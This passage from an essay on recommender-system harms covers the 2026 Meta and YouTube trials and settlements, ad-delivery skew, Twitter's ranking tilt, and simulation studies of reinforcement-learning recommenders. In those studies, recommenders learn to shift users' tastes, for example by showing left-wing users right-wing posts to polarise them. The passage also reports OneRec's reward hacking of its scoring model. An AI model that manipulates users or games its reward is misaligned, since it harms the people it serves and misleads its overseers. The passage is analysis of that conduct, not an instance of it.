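Firms often have only a vague idea of the harm. Facebook's internal researchers described measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". In the public experiments, ranking changes have typically moved well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A manager who sees a decline of 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.04, cannot conclude that the feed does harm. This uncertainty is a good defense for diffuse effects on mood or politics, but a poor one for the 2019 test, where Meta could count the teenagers in a list of recommendations.

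The court gave the 26% figure without the matching figure for ordinary adults. If teenagers had also made up 26% of recommendations to all adults, the problem would have been that Instagram recommended teenagers to everyone, not that it had learned to serve predators in particular. The 80% figure also needs a comparison, because a feature that produces most new connections of every kind would produce most of the bad ones too. These missing comparisons affect which repair would be best, though they don't make the harm any smaller.

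A firm may also keep a harmful system because the alternatives have drawbacks. A contact-suggestion tool helps teenagers find their classmates, and the New Mexico judge accepted that Meta's platforms are valuable to many people, including members of marginalized groups who lack safe communities offline. Some fixes also achieve little. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% and left general well-being unchanged. But a firm that defends a system by citing such trade-offs accepts that it chose to keep it, and the remaining question is whether that choice was reasonable.

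The hardest cases are harms that appear only later. After a month of Facebook's quality-score holdout, the company could see only a gain, so nobody could fairly accuse it of knowingly accepting a loss that took up to two years to show. A critic can still argue that a company with billions of users should run long tests. Without such a duty, the knowing-retention argument gives firms a reason not to measure harm, because a firm can't knowingly keep a harm it never measured, while one that pays researchers to look for problems creates documents that its opponents will later use against it in court.

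### The Los Angeles verdict

In 2026, American courts had to decide some of these questions. The first trial in Los Angeles concerned a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, who said she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report that on 25 March the jury found YouTube and Instagram's owner, Meta, negligent. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. Two of the twelve jurors consistently disagreed, but only nine had to agree on each point.

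Kaley's lawyers built the case around design because of Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. They argued that infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters made the apps defective products, whatever the posts contained. The judge instructed jurors to disregard the content Kaley had seen.

The jurors decided that both companies knew, or should have expected, that their design was dangerous for minors, and that they had failed to warn users adequately. This is close to the knowing-retention argument, but a company can fail to warn users without keeping anything it could have removed. It might in principle answer the charge by adding a warning label and leaving the product as it is.

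Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that jurors saw a Meta document arguing that, to "win big with teens", the company had to "bring them in as tweens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. This evidence concerns the company's goals, not what its software learned.

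On the witness stand, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, based his defense on long-run use, asking why people would keep using a product if they were having a bad experience. Facebook's holdout gives this argument some support in the case of clickbait. The argument is much weaker for compulsive users, because the complaint is that they keep using the product despite a bad experience.

Both companies disputed the cause of Kaley's problems. They pointed out that her medical files recorded abuse at home and that her therapist had never listed social media as a factor. YouTube added that she had watched its short-video feed for an average of about one minute a day. But Kaley's lawyers only had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor", not that the platforms were the only cause or even the main one.

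That test lets a jury reach a verdict without dividing the harm between the company's goals, its trained models and the plaintiff's circumstances. The 70/30 split divides responsibility between two companies but doesn't measure how much of Kaley's illness either of them caused. The focus on design also largely left out the ranking. Autoplay works the same way whichever video comes next, so jurors could judge it without judging any video. They could not judge a formula that shows diet videos to a girl with an eating disorder without also judging the videos, because the harm depends on both the videos and the decision to rank them highly.

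The verdict may be overturned on appeal. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused Meta and YouTube a new trial in June and that both filed notices of appeal in July. Throughout the trial, their lawyers questioned whether the evidence intruded on the protection for users' posts. If an appeals court agrees that it did, the distinction between design and content could fail even for features such as autoplay.

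### New Mexico looks at the objective

New Mexico's case against Meta examined the ranking itself in more depth. In the first phase, a jury found in March that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms, in breach of the state's consumer protection law. It counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. In the second phase, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community.

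The judge accepted Narayanan's explanation that recommendation algorithms optimize for goals set by their developers, and that Meta could have set other goals, such as education, safety or what users say they value. The judge concluded that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. Much of the evidence came from inside the company.

| Date | What Meta's staff had recorded |
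|---|---|
| 2018 | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like" |
| May 2020 | Fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time spent |
| August 2022 | 18.3% of teenagers using Instagram in a given week showed behavior associated with problematic use |
| June 2023 | "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms" |

The 2023 entry bears most directly on the business objective because it means that Meta's formula depended more heavily on predicted engagement for teenagers than for other users. According to the same presentation, teenagers also had worse experiences than adults with the kinds of content and conduct that Meta tries to keep off its platforms. Meta therefore had both facts available, though they do not prove that the first caused the second.

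The evidence on how much harm resulted is less specific. Zachary Ward, an expert witness in health science, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one mental health problem, the share was 21%. Ward relied on published studies and a 2023 state survey, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded. This adjustment cannot remove influences the survey missed, and unhappiness may also lead teenagers to use social media more.

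Ward's estimate also uses a different baseline from the feed experiments. It compares children's lives with social media to their lives without it, so it includes bullying by classmates, lost sleep and messages from strangers, on every company's platforms. Even if the figure is right, it does not show how much harm would disappear if Meta ranked posts by a different objective or switched ranking off.

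A court can find a nuisance without that figure. The judge found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause and ordered the company to repair the damage "to the extent of its contribution". The judge also named Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and X among the companies that share responsibility. Education Week (2026) reports that the judge compared the psychological harm to children with a factory's pollution. The comparison suits a harm that nobody intended, because a factory owner who doesn't want to produce smoke is still responsible for it after measuring it and keeping the furnace burning.

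A judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million to treat young people, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). The judge also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, restrictions on AI chatbots and warnings on the platforms. None of these three measures changes what the feed optimizes. Meta has said it will appeal.

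### What Meta agreed to change

Meta settled the largest case with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia on 26 August, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, and admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion. Meta must limit teenagers' use at night, cap their daily time, hide like counts by default and offer them a non-personalized chronological feed. An independent auditor will have access to the company's data and staff.

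Meta kept infinite scroll and the personalized feed as the default. In its own research, 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to opt in, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default. If teenagers choose the chronological feed as rarely as users opted to hide like counts, nearly all of them will continue to see posts ranked by the objective that the states had complained about.

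About $5 billion of the payment, and some of the stricter time limits, apply only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap come under equivalent rules. In an open letter to YouTube and TikTok, Meta wrote that it could not protect teenagers alone. This version of the trade-off defense has some force. If teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram open TikTok instead, Meta loses their time and they gain little. The same reasoning limits what longer tests can achieve. Facebook's two-year holdout suggests that a company that plans for the long run will remove harms that drive users away, but it still has a reason to keep a compulsive feature if it expects its rivals to keep theirs.

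Further verdicts may come slowly. The second Los Angeles trial was due to test the claims of two more teenagers, who blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for habits that began in early childhood. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the second of them two days after jury selection began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November. Thousands of similar lawsuits are still pending.

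## When does a system do harm that its objective did not ask for?

The lawsuits against Meta were mostly about goals that people at the company had chosen. Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm grows even though the goal stays the same, or when a system favors one group although nobody told it to. A perfect optimizer might have done much the same in three cases that look like failures of learning: a campaign to get people to go to bed, job ads that reach mostly men, and a feed that leans to the political right.

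### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. For one week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the clips' ranking scores for those users. The bonus ended once a user had received one clip, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a typical daily feed. The rest of the ranking formula stayed the same.

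The researchers compared 100,000 users from the campaign group with 100,000 others.

| Measure | Campaign week | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total use | +2.18% | About +1% for six weeks, then no clear difference |
| Watching live streams | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a clip, so the effect on those who did must have been much larger than the group average. Luo and colleagues estimate that the clip nearly doubled recipients' late-night use that week. This is a surprisingly large response to one short video, and the researchers think the recommender system changed as well.

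Luo and colleagues argue that if the system underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so ordinary viewing produces too little evidence to justify changing the recommendations. They call this an "inaction zone". The bonus forced the system to explore by showing a celebrity clip to people who would not otherwise have received one. Some of them watched, and the system learned from their reactions and changed its later recommendations. It still had this data after the week-long bonus ended.

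If this is right, the system's earlier error had limited how much sleep people lost. The platform earns money from advertising, gifts to streamers and sales, which all depend on use, and its formula rewards predicted viewing time, likes and shares. A perfect predictor would have found the hidden demand from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people watch for 20 minutes a night with a chronological feed, 30 with the real ranking and 40 with a perfect optimizer. The objective part of the extra viewing is 20 minutes, and the learned part is −10 because the real ranking falls 10 minutes short of the perfect optimizer. A rise of 14.75% takes the real figure from 30 to about 34 and shrinks the learned part to about −6, so people lose more sleep because the system has become better at pursuing its objective.

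The platform could have kept reactions to the campaign out of the training data. But another accidental exposure might have revealed the same tastes later, so a more lasting fix would be to stop rewarding 3 a.m. viewing.

Luo and colleagues observed how long people used the app and which kinds of video it recommended, but not the system's estimates of anyone's tastes, so the learning is an inference. The best evidence for it is that feeds still differed after the bonus ended. Over the next eight weeks, games had a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group and anime a 2.5% larger share, while books had a 2.4% smaller share and current affairs a 1.3% smaller share. Categories generally gained more if celebrity fans had been seeing a lot of them before the campaign.

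Some of the evidence fits less well. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, which is odd if the system had learned that users like celebrities. Part of the shift could also come from the extra late-night viewing, if people watch more games and less news at 3 a.m. than at noon. The researchers expected the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

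Users also became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category. The system may have been choosing better videos, or the celebrities may have made people fonder of the app. Luo and colleagues cannot fully exclude the second explanation, although they note that live-stream viewing did not rise. A better test would keep the reactions of a random half of the campaign group out of the training data. If late-night use then stayed high only in the half whose reactions were used for training, learning would be the cause.

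### Job ads that reach mostly men

Ad delivery is easier for outsiders to test, because anyone can buy ads and change one thing at a time. An advertiser on Facebook supplies the ad, chooses who is eligible to see it and sets a budget. When there is room for an ad on someone's screen, Facebook runs an automatic auction. The result depends on the bids and on how relevant Facebook's models predict each ad will be to that person.

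Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads to see whom this process would show them to. Their job ads all had the same eligible audience, but the audience reached was 90% male for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

The team then checked whether viewers' reactions were responsible. They took images that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them more than 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the picture. The ads still reached different audiences depending on the hidden image. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

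This shows that an automated prediction skewed the delivery, but the prediction may have been correct. If men are more likely to click on ads for lumber jobs, a perfect click predictor would also favor men.

Prices can skew delivery too. When Ali and colleagues ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. This is probably because other advertisers pay more to reach women, so low-budget ads lose the auctions to reach them. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker had found a similar effect with an ad for careers in science and technology. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), they intended the ad to be gender-neutral, but it reached more men because women cost more to reach.

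A hypothetical auction shows how these causes differ. A job advertiser offers $1 per click, and the platform values each ad at the bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. A man has a 2% chance of clicking, so the job ad is worth 2 cents. The rival ad is worth 1.5 cents, so he sees the job ad. A woman might not be shown the job ad for any of three reasons.

| Reason | Her true chance of clicking | Predicted chance | Value of job ad | Value of rival ad |
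|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price | 2% | 2% | 2 cents | 3 cents |
| Accurate prediction of less interest | 1% | 1% | 1 cent | 1.5 cents |
| Mistaken prediction | 2% | 1% | 1 cent | 1.5 cents |

A perfect predictor would show her the job ad only in the case where the prediction was wrong. In the other two cases, she misses it because people at the platform decided to sell each space to the most valuable ad and to measure value by clicks. Other advertisers also contribute to the price effect, even if none of them meant to hide jobs from women.

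Later audits have mostly shown that the skew exists without separating these causes. For example, *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) examined ads targeted at all US adults and found that scam ads were still shown disproportionately to Hispanic participants. The advertisers' targeting can't explain that skew, but prices, accurate predictions or mistaken predictions still could.

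Legal action has not required deciding whether a harm comes from the business objective or from learned behavior. The US Justice Department sued Meta over skewed delivery of housing ads, and in the settlement Meta agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. Meta introduced it for housing ads in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit ads, according to *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the system monitors who is seeing an ad and, if the audience contains too many men, changes the bidding to slow delivery to men or speed up delivery to women.

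*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) gives the settlement's measure of skew. For sex, it is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of men − actual share of men| + |eligible share of women − actual share of women|)

If half the eligible audience is male and the actual audience is 90% male, the variance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4), or 40%. Among housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, Meta must keep variance by sex below 10% for 91.7% of ads and variance by race below 10% for 81% of ads.

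Correcting the audience directly is a practical remedy because it works whether the skew comes from prices or predictions, but for the same reason its success does not show which of them caused the skew. The remedy also leaves out fields such as education, insurance and health care, where skewed delivery may matter just as much. An advertiser can do something similar without the platform's help by setting separate budgets for different groups. *Into the Unknown* tested this in a real campaign for small business owners, including people whose demographic group was unknown, and reduced the skew while limiting the extra cost.

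### Why Twitter's ranking leaned right

In 2020, Twitter's ranking favored the main right-wing party in most of the countries that Huszár and colleagues studied. The researchers could not explain why, though most of them worked or had worked at Twitter. The result stayed much the same when they left out top government officials, and ranking did not consistently favor governments or oppositions. In the United States, they also examined links to more than five million news articles. Ranking generally favored partisan outlets over centrist ones and right-leaning outlets slightly over left-leaning ones, but the size of these gaps depended on which media bias ratings they used.

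When Twitter released the study, it said that amplification is a problem if it comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. Neither category covers a skew that the model learned without anyone intending it.

One explanation is that right-leaning accounts post more of what the formula rewards. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* tested this on the timelines that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, using equal numbers of left- and right-leaning participants. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's posts were agitating, meaning they stirred up controversy or conflict, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. The ranking gave agitating accounts more reach. Once the researchers adjusted for agitation, verification and attention from Elon Musk, right-leaning accounts no longer had an advantage over neutral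 ones. Left-leaning accounts still lost reach, so these factors explain only part of the gap between left and right.

If agitating posts attract more replies, and people at the firm gave replies a large weight, this part of the tilt comes from the objective.

Musk's own preferences are another possible cause. Accounts that he had replied to or reposted gained more reach than others. He had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts in the sample, about twice as many as expected if his choices were unrelated to politics, and with 28 of the left-leaning ones, about half as many as expected. But the analysis is descriptive, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were already gaining attention.

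The ranked feed also showed Musk's posts to 179 of the 376 participants, compared with 94 for the chronological feed. The same month, Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported that Musk had ordered changes after a Super Bowl tweet did worse than one from President Joe Biden. Engineers reportedly multiplied the scores of Musk's tweets by 1,000. Musk called the article "bogus", according to Fortune (2023). If the report is right, the firm chose to boost his tweets, and the boost required no learning.

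A later jump in views of Musk's posts is harder to interpret. Graham and Andrejevic found that these views rose by 138% after July 2024, when Musk endorsed Donald Trump, while views of other prominent political accounts rose by 57%, The Independent reports. A change to the ranking could explain the difference, but so could public interest in Musk's endorsement. In any case, Musk did not buy Twitter until 2022, so his ownership cannot explain the tilt in 2020.

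Some rules could also favor one side without mentioning politics. Bekavac and Mayer found that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for other viewers. This would help whichever side bought more subscriptions. But *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that paying accounts had no advantage over unverified ones, so the rule probably does not explain much of the tilt in that sample. X's 2025 code labels posts as left, right or neutral, but nothing in the released code uses the label for ranking.

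The remaining possibility is that the predictors learned to associate right-leaning posts with engagement and applied that association too widely. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account and reacted to posts according to a fixed persona.

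| Change in share of feed due to ranking | Left-leaning personas | Right-leaning personas |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| Toxic posts | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |

A system that only gave people more of what they agreed with would not increase right-leaning posts equally for both groups. The accounts had short histories, so X's model may have relied heavily on how other people had reacted to the same posts. If those people leaned right, the model could have recommended right-leaning posts to everyone. That would be a learned error, but the numbers would be the same if engineers had written a general boost for right-leaning posts.

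Other audits found a less uniform pattern. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, ranking gave far-left participants 21.8% more exposure to the far-left accounts they followed. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) found that test accounts mostly saw more of their own side, and that right-leaning accounts gained most among posts from strangers. These results could both be true if X's ranking personalizes posts from followed accounts fairly well but favors the right when it recommends strangers, about whom the model has less evidence.

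Different evidence would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's preferences | Compare the feed before and after each change to the code or its settings | The tilt changes when people change a rule |
| Engagement patterns | Rank the same posts by how each user actually reacts | The tilt remains |
| Learned associations | Compare predicted and actual reactions to posts from each side | The model overestimates reactions to right-leaning posts or underestimates reactions to left-leaning ones |

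On present evidence, engagement patterns are the most likely cause of the tilt that existed before Musk, and intervention by the company probably added to Musk's own reach in 2023. Nobody outside the company can tell how much comes from learned errors, because that requires access to the model's predictions.

### Checking predictions against what people did

Engineers can look for such errors with a calibration test. A predictor is calibrated if its estimates are right on average, so about 2% of the posts it gives a 2% chance of a reply should get one. Engineers have to test each group of users and type of content separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. These invented figures are for posts shown to Democrats, with equal numbers of views for each type.

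| Posts | Predicted reply rate | Actual reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Right-leaning | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| All | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A formula that rewards replies will put right-leaning posts first, although these users reply more often to left-leaning ones and the predictor looks perfect overall. Correcting the predictor would reverse the order without changing the objective. An error that doubled every estimate would not have affected the order.

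The test does not need much data by a platform's standards. With reply rates of around 1%, about 40,000 independent views per group are enough for a gap of 0.1 percentage points to be twice its standard error. Outsiders, however, lack the access they need to run it. The code X released in 2025 sends posts to a ranking model that X did not release, so Bekavac and Mayer suggest that researchers request scores for matched posts with one feature changed, such as the author's verification badge. Testing by race also requires knowing users' race. Facebook gave Ali and colleagues no racial breakdown of their audiences, so they had to develop their own method.

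The way to check whether an ad system underestimates women's interest is to compare men and women with the same predicted chance of clicking. If the women click more often, the system has underestimated their chance of clicking. Comparing the overall click rates of men and women can mislead. If women are more expensive to reach, an ad may win auctions only for the women who seem most likely to click, and their click rate will be high even if every prediction is accurate.

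Calibration tests can't check predictions about posts that the system never shows. Before the sleep campaign, the Chinese platform's predictions could have looked accurate for every video it recommended, while it had no data on the celebrity videos it wrongly ignored. A platform can collect the missing data by showing a few posts at random. With 400 million daily users and about 400 videos each, giving one place in 10,000 to a random video would produce about 16 million test views a day. The risk, as the sleep campaign shows, is that the same data could teach the system how to keep people watching.

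A predictor can pass the test and still be wrong about individuals. If half of a group never replies to a type of post and the other half replies 10% of the time, predicting a 5% reply rate for everyone is calibrated but wrong for each person. An accurate predictor can also have a bad objective, as with the health-risk score, which predicted costs instead of illness.

When the test finds an error, a platform can estimate its effect by correcting the predictions, reranking the same posts and counting how many harmful ones leave the top of the feed. An ad platform can likewise rerun its auctions with corrected predictions. If a job ad would still reach mostly men, the remaining skew comes from prices or real differences in how often men and women click.

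## Do recommenders learn to change the people who use them?

A recommender's predictions can improve because the system gets better at judging people, or because its recommendations make people easier to predict. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the second possibility to argue that learned behavior can cause harm. He argues that a system rewarded for clicks may learn to change users' tastes until their clicks are more predictable. If people with extreme political views click more predictably than moderates, the system could push moderates toward the extremes, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

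The argument requires only that people's tastes respond to what they see and that training favors whatever recommendations lead to more clicks later. The software doesn't have to understand people or intend anything.

### Why the time horizon matters

An ordinary predictor learns by comparing its estimate for an item with what the user did with that item. If the item also changes what the user clicks on tomorrow, that change doesn't affect the item's score, so the training provides no incentive to cause it.

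Reinforcement learning is different. It adjusts a system to increase the total reward from a series of actions:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Engineers choose the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the reward for the current item counts.

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 40% chance of clicking on a video about a political feud. Gardening videos don't change the user's tastes, but seeing one feud video raises the chance of clicking on the next one to 80%.

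| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Gardening | Feud | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Feud | Gardening | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Feud | Feud | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 |

A system that scores each video separately shows gardening twice, even if its predictions are perfect. A system that maximizes total clicks shows the feud twice, accepting fewer expected clicks on the first video to get more on the second. If the second click is discounted by a factor γ, the feud is still the better choice whenever γ is above one third. The user has also become more predictable, since a guess of "click" is now right 80% of the time instead of 50%.

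Over a longer horizon, smaller changes in taste can increase total clicks. If the first feud video raised the chance of a click only to 52%, two feud videos would yield 0.92 clicks, compared with 1.0 for two gardening videos. Over ten videos, the feud would yield 0.4 + (9 × 0.52) = 5.08 clicks, compared with 5.0 for gardening.

A recommender can change people even if it has no incentive to. If the item-by-item system happened to show the feud video once, it would keep showing feuds, because 80% is higher than 50%. An accidental exposure can also change the system's estimates instead of the user's tastes. Luo and colleagues explain the sleep-reminder experiment this way.

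### A news recommender that changed its audience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the incentive can return even when each predictor learns from one item at a time. They simulated a news service with several types of user. The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict clicks. Whenever it put an article at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Users came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they disliked it.

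The researchers then added an outer training loop that ran 20 copies of the recommender in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster and further. Above about 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it, probably because copies that happened to make their users easier to predict scored well and were kept.

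The researchers designed this simulation so that users change under any recommender. They found that the outer loop increased the change, although the measure of success stayed the same.

The proposed remedy was to move each copy to a different simulated audience at every step, so that no copy could benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in two simpler tests but not in the news simulation. The remedy would also be hard to use on a real platform, because it assumes that the audiences don't influence one another.

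Setting γ to 0 was not always enough either. In one of the simpler tests, a learner that was supposed to ignore the future still gave up immediate reward for later reward in three of five runs. It credited its current action with the benefits of its previous one because the two actions were usually the same.

Companies run something like this outer loop when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best results. Each version may score items one at a time, but a two-week launch test measures what people do after the recommendations have had time to affect them. A version that makes people slightly easier to please has an advantage in that test, even if no engineer was looking for that effect.

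### Showing left-wing users right-wing posts

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) gave the system a long horizon directly. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a 75% chance. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

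The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward from each possible action. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, when these users had become more partisan, it showed them mostly left-wing posts.

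A rough calculation shows how changing a user's taste could increase clicks. If a strong-left user's taste stays the same, 30 left-wing posts yield 12 clicks. If ten right-wing posts were enough to raise the user's click rate on left-wing posts to the 75% limit, those ten would yield 1 click and the next 20 left-wing posts would yield 15, for a total of 16.

The system did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whose tastes it could not shift, what they already liked. The strategy also generalized to kinds of users not in the training data.

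Kasirzadeh and Evans did not test a remedy, but they compared the system with a crude alternative that chose the first ten posts at random and then stuck with whichever source had done best. The alternative earned a similar reward, which suggests that giving up the manipulation might reduce the reward only slightly. The comparison is imperfect because about three of the ten random posts would come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarized people somewhat by accident.

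Under one definition, a system exploits its influence over users if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not affect anyone's tastes. Researchers can create that world in a simulation but not with real people.

### What it costs to leave tastes alone

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al. (2022) measured the downside of a remedy. In their simulation, people with certain tastes choose more consistently than others, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The simulated users also drift toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy.

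The remedy adds two terms to the reward: how much the recommended items would have engaged users with their original tastes, and how much the items would have engaged them with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. The table gives the total engagement with each system's recommendations, judged by these two sets of tastes and by users' actual tastes.

| Recommender | Tastes users now have | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
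|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but with items that would not have engaged users at all if they had kept their original tastes. The short-horizon system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

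Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from their remedy as slight. That is fair relative to the short-horizon system, since the loss is about 8%, but the loss is 30% relative to the unrestricted long-horizon system, which a company would otherwise use. In a more realistic version, where the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past records, the loss was 14%.

The remedy's added terms can also penalize changes that people would welcome, such as an interest in astronomy that a good recommendation awakens but random videos would not. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift people's tastes from a baseline, in total and at each step. This would allow gradual change, but somebody would still have to choose the baseline and the caps.

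A firm could avoid these costs by keeping the horizon short, but a system that ignores its influence on people cannot prevent the harm that influence causes. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, prove a version of this. Their recommender never shows harmful items, but users who reject its suggestions may find such items elsewhere. The system maximizes:

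P(click) − λ × P(harm), where P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × h

Here λ is the weight on harm, and h is the chance that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. If tastes are fixed, h is fixed too, so more clicks always mean less harm, and the feed with the most clicks is best for every value of λ. If people's tastes move toward what they click on, a popular feed can raise h over time, and only a system that accounts for this shift can avoid raising h. In a test that combined real film ratings with simulated users, systems that accounted for the shift performed up to 77% better than simpler ones at balancing clicks against harm.

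A recommender that plans ahead can therefore either exploit changes in taste or prevent them, depending on its reward. But the simulations all assume that recommendations change tastes, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the long-horizon system would exploit this. The simulations show that the behavior is possible, but they don't show how common it is.

### What production systems optimize

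Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulation of this kind happens in practice. No public study of a deployed feed has measured it since, although reinforcement learning has become more common in production.

The best-documented example is OneRec, which the Chinese company Kuaishou uses in short-video apps with 400 million daily users. It replaces the usual sequence of gathering, filtering and ranking with one model that generates recommendations directly. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model was handling about a quarter of requests and had increased time spent by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on a lighter version. Kuaishou reports gains of this size as a success, so it would be unlikely to adopt a remedy that reduced engagement by anything like 14% or 30%.

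OneRec uses reinforcement learning with a short horizon. During training, it generates 512 videos for a sampled user, and a separate model scores each one by how likely the user is to watch it, like it and so on. Training then makes OneRec more likely to generate the high-scoring videos. The scores don't include anything the user does afterward, so this stage doesn't directly reward the system for changing people's tastes.

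The training produced an unintended strategy that exploited the scoring model rather than the users. In one comparison, learning from its own latest output raised OneRec's predicted viewing score by 5.6%, but time spent in the app rose by only 0.04%. Kuaishou's engineers attribute this to slight reward hacking, meaning that the system scored well without doing what the score was meant to measure. They also found that OneRec, left unfiltered, showed more clips from "viral content farms" that repackage other people's videos. Lowering the reward for these clips once they exceeded a set share reduced their exposure by 9.59%, with no significant loss of viewing time.

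The next version, OneRec-V2, rewards a video according to how long the user played it compared with videos of similar length in that user's history. It still rewards one video at a time. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the model does not directly optimize long-term value and that the team plans to work toward doing so.

When the new version handled every request for a test group, views of videos new to the platform ("cold-start" videos) fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on the lighter one. Cluster density rose by 12% and 8%, respectively, which probably means that recommendations were concentrated on fewer kinds of video. A narrower feed might change people's tastes over time even if the recommender had no incentive to change them, but Kuaishou did not report whether their tastes had changed.

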